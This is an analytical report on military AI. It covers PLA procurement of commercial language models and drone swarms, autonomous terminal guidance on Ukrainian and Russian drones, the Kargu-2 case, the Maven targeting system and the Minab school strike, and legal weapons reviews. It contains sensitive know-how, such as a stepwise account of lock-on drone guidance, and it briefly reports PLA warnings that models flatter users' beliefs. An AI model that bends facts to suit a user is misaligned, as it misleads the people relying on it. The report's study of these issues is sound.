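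Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state arms industry supplying a complete military system. The flights show that the PLA uses the drone, but they show little about how much of the flying or surveillance it does autonomously.

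### Commercial language models

Several PLA units have asked for language models, which can help staff officers draft reports as they help companies. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

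The published description doesn't specify what the unit intended the language model to do in the vehicle system. The model might turn an officer's spoken order into a formatted task, with conventional software then steering the vehicles, or it might decide which vehicle goes where. Errors would be easier to catch in the first arrangement because the officer could read the task before sending it.

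IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a later investigation by two US House committees traced PLA interest in commercial models back to at least October 2024. A notice from that month called for models from the Beijing developer Zhipu to run on a military office network. The committees also cited a notice containing the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attacks. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrases from a notice for a cyber range in Anhui province, so the two reports may describe the same project.

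McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "deploying" these models, but their evidence consists of requests. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The public record shows only that the PLA wanted these models. PLA use is still quite likely, because many Chinese models are free to download and a unit that runs one on its own servers need not publish a notice.

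Researchers in Chinese military institutions have also trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In this technique, known as distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The weaker model can pick up the stronger one's mistakes along with its skills, so a military that relies on distillation would need to test for inherited errors.

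### Remote control, fixed programs and autonomy

China has displayed many unmanned vehicles since 2025. Whether they count as military AI depends on who or what makes the decisions during a mission.

A remote-controlled vehicle may contain no AI. A pre-programmed vehicle follows a plan made beforehand. Hundreds of drones in a light show can form a dragon this way, each flying a stored path. An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings and changes its plan accordingly, for example by taking over the search area of a drone that has crashed.

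An observer could tell these kinds of drone apart on film only if something went wrong, which manufacturers have little reason to show. A remotely controlled drone loses contact with its pilot if an enemy jams the radio link, and a drone with a fixed program goes to where the target used to be if the target moves.

The most specific public claim about a Chinese drone swarm comes from a January 2026 state television broadcast, cited in RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). According to the broadcast, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, were testing swarm software on real drones, and one operator could control more than 200 of them. The drones flew in precise formations and divided up tasks such as watching several targets.

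One operator could not fly 200 drones by ordinary remote control, because giving each drone just five seconds of attention would take almost 17 minutes. The drones may have been a true swarm, but they could also have followed stored paths or received every task by radio from a single computer on the ground. A system run by one computer can adapt to events, but it fails if the enemy destroys the computer or jams the link. The account of the broadcast mentions no jamming, lost drones or unexpected targets, so it doesn't show which kind of system the researchers had.

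Engineers publishing in PLA-linked journals are working on the harder version of drone swarming. Wang and colleagues found studies on planning paths for many drones, dividing targets among them, and "event-triggered" formation control, in which a drone reduces radio traffic by updating its neighbours only when something has changed enough to matter. The steady stream of papers on such basic problems suggests that swarming is not yet a mature capability in China.

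The military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. State media had promised a "high degree of intelligentization". The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, gave three examples: unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment.

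Wang and colleagues note that footage has also shown the GJ-11 combat drone working with a crewed J-20 fighter. The footage is evidence that the two aircraft can fly together, but it doesn't show whether the fighter's crew was directing the drone, somebody on the ground was steering it, or both aircraft were flying an agreed route.

At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can carry sensors, a robotic arm, automatic rifles or rocket launchers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026). Another state company, Aerospace Times Feihong, showed an upgraded version of Hongshan, its system for managing groups of drones, ground vehicles and boats. The 2024 version concentrated on coordinated drone flights, while the new one connects different types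 of vehicle, according to Liang's *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026), a state media article that relays the industry's own description. The award data lists Feihong as the winner of six PLA contracts, including one for simulating several types of small drone. These contracts make a PLA purchase of Hongshan plausible but don't establish one.

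Two attack drones at the show, the Cloud Shadow-200 and Cloud Shadow-500, drew attention for their planned production numbers. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a state newspaper's report that the production lines could make 10,000 a year and at most 100,000. The drones can supposedly attack in autonomous swarms, and the manufacturer can refine them through "continuous updates based on operational data". Frequent updates would help the drones keep up with an enemy's countermeasures, but each update would also need new tests, which the story doesn't mention.

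Displays at the Zhuhai air show are weaker evidence of the PLA's equipment than military parades are. The PLA parades equipment it has at least acquired, while exhibitors at Zhuhai are also looking for customers, and some of the systems shown there were still prototypes.

### How PLA writers see AI

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and in official media. They found that PLA writers are mainly interested in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. These writers want AI to speed up each step, combine information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, coordinate many machines, and move data quickly between them.

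At present, planners generally decide in advance which unit will strike which target. Two officers from an air defence brigade described a scheme in which commanders would instead issue a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each would do and assign the strikes, much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers.

CNA (2026), a US research organization, finds that Chinese analysts often define what China needs by comparison with American capabilities, with the implied aim of completing the kill chain faster than US forces can. Putting speed first leaves less time for human checks.

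PLA writers worry that AI could fail them through hidden backdoors, fake signals, and models that invent facts. Researchers at a PLA army institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software selects and stop looking for other explanations. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, PLA Daily warned in June 2026 that models could also bend the facts to suit what a user already believes. An officer who expects an attack might then get an assessment that one is coming.

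The writers also worry about data and personnel. Sensors work poorly underwater and few datasets exist, and complex air combat is so rare that it yields little training data. The writers propose gathering more data in varied conditions, generating artificial data, and designing programs that can learn from few examples. One group suggested lending officers to big civilian construction projects that use AI, so that the officers get used to working with it.

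Wang and colleagues found little in the journals they reviewed about AI escaping human control or the risk of it escalating a crisis. They suggest that PLA researchers may not take these risks seriously, may write about them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists, but their evidence doesn't show which of these explains the gap. They relied partly on abstracts because many of the journals don't provide full texts online.

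### How far along is the PLA?

| Claimed capability | Rung it reaches | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing targets on land, at sea and in space | Wanted | Notices in Probasco and colleagues |
| Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once | Wanted | One notice in the same study |
| DeepSeek and other commercial language models | Wanted | Notices in McFaul and Bresnick and IANS |
| Decision support software | Bought | Awards in McFaul and colleagues |
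| Unmanned vehicles in the 2025 parade | Bought | The parade itself |
| One operator directing more than 200 drones | Working, if state television is right | Broadcast cited by Wang and colleagues |
| A combat drone flying with a crewed fighter | Working, with unknown autonomy | Footage cited in the same paper |
| AI in military warehouses | Used, by the units' own account | PLA media reports in the same paper |
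| TB-001 surveillance drone | Used, with unknown autonomy | Flights near Japan and Taiwan |
| Hongshan, armed robot wolves, Cloud Shadow drones | None yet | Manufacturers' displays and claims |

Nothing here reaches "used safely". The highest rungs belong to warehouses and to an aircraft that may need little AI.

Some analysts think China is further along than outsiders assume, and they point to the breadth of this activity. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, examines a rapid push to build AI into the armed forces. In their procurement study, the same researchers argue that America's lead in the best commercial models doesn't guarantee that its military will adopt AI faster. Many military tasks don't need the best model. A country with strong civilian AI companies, a dominant drone industry and buyers who want results in six months could put adequate systems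 into service while a rival is still working on better ones. Wang and colleagues add that AI may favour large numbers of cheap machines over small numbers of expensive ones, which would suit Chinese factories.

Some analysts doubt that China's purchases and prototypes will turn into fighting power. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, raises the question from the standpoint of a Japanese staff officer. Bresnick collected Chinese specialists' own doubts from 59 journal articles published from 2020 to 2022, though some of those doubts may be out of date. The strongest recent evidence for the sceptical view comes from Wang and colleagues, who found many reports about AI in logistics, education and training simulations, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate machines in battle. The PLA also lacks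 the combat data that such systems need, because it has not fought a recent war.

Hardware is a less convincing reason for doubt. According to McFaul and Bresnick, PLA units have issued hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware, which suggests they prefer it for some jobs. But some of the requests are small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt an existing model, but far too few to train a leading one. Chinese companies do that training, and the PLA can use the finished models. A chip shortage would therefore hurt the PLA mostly by slowing those companies.

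The optimists' evidence is also narrower than the number of publications suggests. The procurement study, the Foreign Affairs essay and the article on chips all come from one small group working with PLA notices. Claims also tend to become stronger as others repeat them. The Decoder's summary of the essay says the PLA "is testing" AI for combat vehicles and target acquisition, but the underlying documents only ask companies for bids.

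On balance, the evidence shows that the PLA is experimenting widely with AI and makes some routine use of it in logistics. It doesn't yet show AI-driven combat systems in ordinary units, but this doesn't prove there are none, because the PLA may be less willing to publicize combat systems than logistics. Repeat orders for the same product would be better evidence of adoption than another parade, as would exercise reports that name the unit and describe what its drones did after losing contact with their operators.

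## What recent wars have shown about other states' systems

An armed force can hide a trial that goes badly, but it has much less control over evidence from a war. The enemy collects its crashed drones and often publishes what it finds inside. Phones and drone cameras film attacks, and relatives, legislators and sometimes the UN ask questions about civilian deaths. Soldiers talk to journalists, as Israeli intelligence officers did about the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, and manufacturers promote their products to win the next contract.

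The strike on the school in Minab shows how quickly secrecy can fail. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported in an NPR story that Iranian state media had released video of missiles that looked like American Tomahawks, along with photographs of Tomahawk parts. About two weeks after the strike, according to Erfan, NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon assessment had also identified a Tomahawk. Observers could tell from the video and photographs whose missile it was, but not how the school had become a target.

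### A drone that flies on after jamming

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and a radio. The pilot sees what the drone sees, which is why soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone, and steers it into the target. Jammers can drown out the radio signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Engineers on both sides therefore add a small computer that can fly the last stretch alone. In simplified form, an attack with such a drone goes like this:

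1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio.
2. The pilot sees a vehicle on the screen and marks it with a box. Some systems draw boxes around likely targets, and the pilot picks one.
3. The computer stores the visual pattern inside the box.
4. In each new video frame, it looks for the patch that best matches the pattern, and updates the pattern as the vehicle turns or grows larger.
5. It measures how far the patch is from the drone's line of flight and steers to close the gap.
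6. The radio link fails. Steps 4 and 5 don't need the link, so the drone keeps following the vehicle until it hits.

Most people would not call this an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target in step 2, but nobody can call off the attack after step 6. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that the range at which software recognizes targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36 seconds, which is enough time for a bus to pull up next to the target.

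Step 4 can also go wrong, because the computer only follows a pattern and has no concept of a vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It reports that both armies had trouble with machine learning on drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which unspool a thin cable that jammers can't affect.

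| Drone | Who picks the target | What happens under jamming | Can a person still stop the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary radio control | The pilot | The pilot loses control | No, but the drone usually misses |
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | Nothing, because commands travel through the cable | Yes, as long as the cable holds |
| Lock-on | The pilot, before the link fails | The drone follows the marked target | No |
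| Self-searching | Software | The drone goes on searching | Only through some other link |

### What the hit rates measure

Autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, according to CSIS's Ukraine study. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell this technology. These round figures are probably estimates by experienced people rather than logged counts.

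These success rates fit the study's figures for drones used per target. At a 10–20% success rate, a unit needs five to ten drones on average for one hit, and at 70–80% it needs fewer than two. The study gives eight or nine drones per target without the technology and one or two with it. However, it also reports a three- to fourfold improvement, which is possible only if the starting rate was near 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. "Hit" is also a fairly loose term here, because Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

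These rates measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose, but not how often the pilot chose correctly. The evidence on software that recognizes targets is more mixed. CSIS found that it counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, while Matviyuk estimated in Livingstone's story that it catches less than half of targets. Both may be right about different systems or months. CSIS adds that the models constantly need new data because the enemy keeps changing its disguises.

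### Changing the software at the front

Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly. For example, if Russian crews start covering their trucks with a new kind of netting and the drones stop recognizing them, pilots send back video, engineers label the trucks and retrain the model, and the unit loads the new version before later flights. Companies get training data from their own combat operations, social media, and the defence ministry, which selects relevant material and lets them train on it in a protected environment.

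Russia's drone development is partly decentralized. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that civilian engineers and volunteers build drones in garages, and that the state pays for mass production once a design has worked in battle. Private drone schools pass soldiers' complaints directly to engineers. CSIS followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some closed or semi-closed, where developers discuss technical problems. Chinese military engineers are not known to have similar discussions that outsiders can follow.

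Fast updates keep drones useful, but they also mean that some testing happens only after the software is in use. A hit rate measured in March may not apply to the software that a unit flies in May. The update for netted trucks could make the model more likely to mistake a farmer's covered lorry for a military one, and engineers would notice only if they also tested the new version on pictures of civilian vehicles. Outsiders don't know how regularly either side runs such tests.

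### What captured Russian drones contained

A Ukrainian drone unit, the Birds of Magyar, published a video analysis of a captured Russian FPV drone with guidance for the final approach. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, the unit had the drone only because jamming brought it down before it locked onto a target. Because drones whose guidance works usually explode, captured ones are good evidence of design but a poor sample for judging performance.

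The most important case is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), its computer uses a Jetson Orin module from the US company Nvidia on a Chinese board. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) also lists a downward-pointing Chinese laser sensor, which may help the drone match the terrain below to a map. Russia has reportedly flown V2Us in groups of two to about six. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, said that Russia had started training them to dodge Ukraine's small interceptor drones.

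Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. CSIS's Russia study calls this likely, because Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in intercepted drones, and because V2Us appeared to choose targets and coordinate in places where jamming would have cut off a pilot.

But the hardware leaves some doubt. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem that works with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Where there is phone coverage, such a modem could in principle carry video to a pilot and commands back. It could also just report the drone's position, and different batches of the drone may have different parts. The Jetson chip can run AI models, so the drone could recognize soldiers, but how well it does so depends on how effectively those models were trained, according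 to the British trade publication Calibre Defence.

Even CSIS is inconsistent about the V2U. *Defining Autonomy*, a later CSIS paper, calls it "fully autonomous" but also states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". The second phrase sets a higher standard, under which a drone receives only a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. A drone that patrols a programmed area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a truck would not meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon.

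CSIS's Russia study also says that Russia has kept deploying and modifying the V2U although it has killed or injured civilians. These casualties are serious evidence about the safety of its use, but they don't show what went wrong. The software may have misidentified its targets, or the crew may have sent the drone to a populated place without caring what was there.

Ukraine has made weaker claims about other Russian drones. Its intelligence service found an Nvidia Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports only that the computer "is believed to" enable target recognition and guidance in the final approach.

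Component counts need similar care. Militarnyi reported in a headline that most of the V2U's parts come from China, while CSIS attributes more than half of the AI-related components in Russian drones to American companies and less than 9% to Chinese ones. CSIS counted 705 processors, memory units, sensors and similar parts from many kinds of drone, and sorted them by where the company is headquartered. Militarnyi looked at all the parts of a single model. Ukraine wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips, but others can check photographs of the chips.

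Investigators would learn less about AI from a wrecked Ukrainian drone. Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software because the enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. The encryption also keeps independent researchers from learning which objects the software treats as targets.

### What each side says about autonomy

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people still make the decision to attack and can override the autonomous functions. They want as much autonomy as possible for other tasks, since Russia has far more soldiers. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainians often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous". In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the robots remotely.

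Russia's public strategies mostly describe AI and drones in civilian terms. In April 2025, President Putin called for "protected" Russian AI in automated command systems, which is a statement about priorities. The specific claims about the V2U drone come from Ukraine, whose soldiers can see it in action but not its instructions.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces had retreated. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, as an example of the autonomous weapons, which it said "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces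 the passage in its casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Many readers took this as the first known case of a machine killing people on its own decision. That conclusion depends on the claims that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, that it attacked these troops, that it did so in autonomous mode, and that it killed somebody. The panel's wording supports the first claim fairly well. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone with a pilot. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do but doesn't tie that ability to any particular attack. Al-Monitor (2021) and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, both noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone was killed.

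The Kargu-2 has both a manual and an autonomous mode, according to KPBS (2021), so even a wreck recovered in Libya would not have shown which one the crew used. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone strikes autonomously. The denial is also weak evidence, since the company had advertised machine learning and had its reputation to protect. A log from the drone or its ground station, or testimony from the crew, could settle which mode was used, but dozens of news stories that repeat the same UN paragraph can't, because they are all one source.

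Autonomous use of the Kargu-2 in Libya is possible but unproven. The evidence for autonomous use of the V2U is much stronger, because Ukraine has recovered several of the drones and published details of their parts, and soldiers have repeatedly watched them.

### What Maven takes in and puts out

Unlike Russian drones, the American Maven Smart System leaves no wreckage to examine, because it is software on secret networks. But US officials and its main builder, the data company Palantir, talk about it readily. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on their demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

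Maven shows drone and satellite video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same system.

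A language model lets users ask the system questions in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. Maven has used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprinted New York Times story, says that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven. The Decoder may be crediting Claude with what the whole system produced.

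Nearly all the published figures about Maven measure speed. An anonymous official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times faster. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw quoted Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that one person now did work that had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. CSIS's article on Maven says that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rates.

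### AI in the war with Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. Many teams worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before, so the strike rate doesn't show how much attention each target received.

Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Cooper, said that AI could do in seconds what had taken hours or days. Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). US forces' use of AI for targeting in Iran is therefore well established, but much less is known about what it did in any particular attack. Chatham House's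 *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) called its exact use unclear.

The inquiry into the Minab strike offers the closest look so far, though what is known of it comes only from leaks. The error began years before the war. The school building was part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall separated the two, probably between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan, summarizing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The site therefore remained listed as military.

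Several later checks also failed. Officers are supposed to compare old target records with recent imagery. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

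Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is the most direct claim about AI's role, and it rests on unnamed officials and an unpublished review. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person made the final decision. This is his opinion, though the policy makes it probable.

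No public evidence shows that the software misread an image or invented a location, though outsiders can't rule this out. Experts told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that they didn't know what intelligence the system had received, and that language models occasionally "flip a digit around". But the old database entry explains the strike without any such malfunction.

It is harder to say whether a slower process would have saved the children. With several hours per target, somebody might have opened a recent satellite image and seen the playground. But the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry. The sources interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the strike, as had the officials who spoke to The New York Times in March.

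Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released them. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* lists the school attack among the strikes the experts cited.

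### Errors that nobody outside can count

CENTCOM responded to the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. If the function checks only the database that listed the school as a base, it will find nothing wrong. To catch such an error, it needs separate evidence, such as new imagery or the school's own website, which Air Force Times reports was online before the war.

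Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. If he is right, Minab would partly be a failure to set the right requirements, which is the first step in the chain of safeguards. Staff relied on Maven for a check that, according to Palantir, it was never meant to perform.

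Even a full report on Minab would not show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. If 1% of the 13,000 targets in the first month were mistakes, there were 130 mistakes; if 0.1% were, there were 13. The public can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, because it mostly hears about errors that kill many people in places with cameras, and rarely about a missile that destroys an empty warehouse by mistake. There is also no published error rate for similar strikes planned without Maven, so it is hard to test whether AI made targeting more or less accurate.

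The evidence on drone warfare in Ukraine has the same gap. Units post videos of hits far more readily than videos of misses, and no public record shows how often a drone has locked onto the wrong object or how many of the V2U's victims were civilians. Much of the data needed for such a count probably exists. Pilots can record their drones' video until the link fails, and Maven's users can watch the effects of a strike on the same screen they used to order it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the US military systematically analyse its missions afterwards to learn how autonomous systems behave and where they fail.

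## Legal review and approval before a weapon is fielded

States are supposed to catch some of a weapon's faults before it enters service. In a weapons review, lawyers determine whether troops could use a new weapon lawfully. Senior officials may then have to approve its development or fielding, and they can reject a lawful weapon if it is unreliable or conflicts with policy.

### What a weapons review asks

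Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In practice, reviewers ask roughly these questions:

1. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
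2. Does it cause suffering that serves no military purpose?
3. Can troops direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
5. If it is lawful in general, where and how must troops not use it?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so reviewers mostly have to decide whether troops can direct one at military targets, and under what conditions. That depends on the weapon's error rates and where it is used. As an illustration, suppose a drone's software recognizes 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road near the front with 100 military and 10 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 90 military vehicles and probably no civilian ones. Near a town with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian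 ones. Lawyers could reasonably approve the drone for the road and forbid its use near the town, but only if testers had given them both error rates.

China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and France are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and India are not, although the law of war still limits how they may use any weapon. The United States has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules since 1974.

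Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state and doesn't require the result to be published. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a party reviews its weapons carefully or not at all. Reviews can still be made public, as in 1997, when a US military law journal printed the legal opinion on a combat shotgun.

It is also unclear how much targeting software falls under Article 36. A program that proposes targets may shape an attack more than the missile does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US military should treat the whole software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring decision support systems like Maven under rules written for weapons.

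### Software that changes after the review

A legal review of an artillery shell can remain valid for decades because the shell stays the same, but software changes whenever engineers retrain it, as Ukrainian drone companies often do. A weapon could also keep learning in the field, so that its behaviour would change without a software update.

If an update causes a drone to attack lorries as well as armoured vehicles, the earlier legal opinion no longer describes the weapon. But reviewing every version from scratch would be slow. If a unit loads new software every two weeks and a review takes two months, the unit will load about four new versions during a single review.

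Lawyers can approve a range of behaviour for a weapon instead of reviewing every update. The range might cover use against certain types of target, in certain terrain, with an error rate below a set limit. An update then needs a new review only if it takes the weapon outside that range. This is quicker, but it works only if somebody tests each update well enough to notice when that happens.

### China's papers of 2021 and 2022

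Chinese diplomats have set out their country's position mainly at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum that discusses autonomous weapons and decides by consensus. In a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, submitted in December 2021, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and keep humans ultimately responsible. It also recommended sorting military AI into tiers and categories, so that states avoid using immature technology that could do serious harm.

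A tiered scheme for weapons would need an approval procedure, because somebody has to decide each weapon's tier and what each tier requires. China has not published any tiers for its own weapons.

China's July 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, most of which China had already listed in a 2018 paper. The paper is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. This is the only reading that makes sense, because one of the characteristics is lethality, which ordinary weapons such as rifles also have.

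A good test case is a hypothetical loitering munition that a crew sends to circle over an area for an hour. It searches for armoured vehicles and attacks the first one it finds without human approval, but the crew can recall it by radio until it dives.

| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Does the munition have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal charge | Yes |
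| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the crew chose the area and can step in |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No, because the crew can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, because it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software stays fixed during the flight |

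The munition is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, but only one of the five characteristics clearly applies to it. Removing the recall function would add a second and perhaps settle whether it meets the autonomy characteristic. The munition would still not count as unacceptable under the definition, because it would neither kill indiscriminately nor learn by itself. Even a traditional landmine falls outside the definition, because it does not learn.

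A weapon with all five characteristics in China's definition would be useless to most armies, because it would be as dangerous to their own troops as to the enemy. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets. A ban based on this definition would therefore prohibit almost no weapons that a state might want and could now lawfully build.

The paper's other category, acceptable weapons, is much more demanding. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must be lawful and under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out the Ukrainian and Russian drones that continue towards a marked target after jamming has cut the radio link. The recallable munition would also stop meeting the conditions as soon as an enemy jammed it.

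This leaves a large gap. For example, a drone that nobody can call back but that attacks only tanks fits neither category, and the paper doesn't specify how states should treat it. If the PLA fielded only weapons that met the conditions for acceptable ones, its requirements would be among the strictest in the world, but if it ruled out only weapons that met the definition of unacceptable ones, it could field nearly anything. No public evidence shows which test, if either, PLA officials apply.

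Later Chinese statements have been more general. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked states to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, China and the United States both did not join a non-binding declaration that stressed risk assessments and robust testing, Waldersee reported for Reuters.

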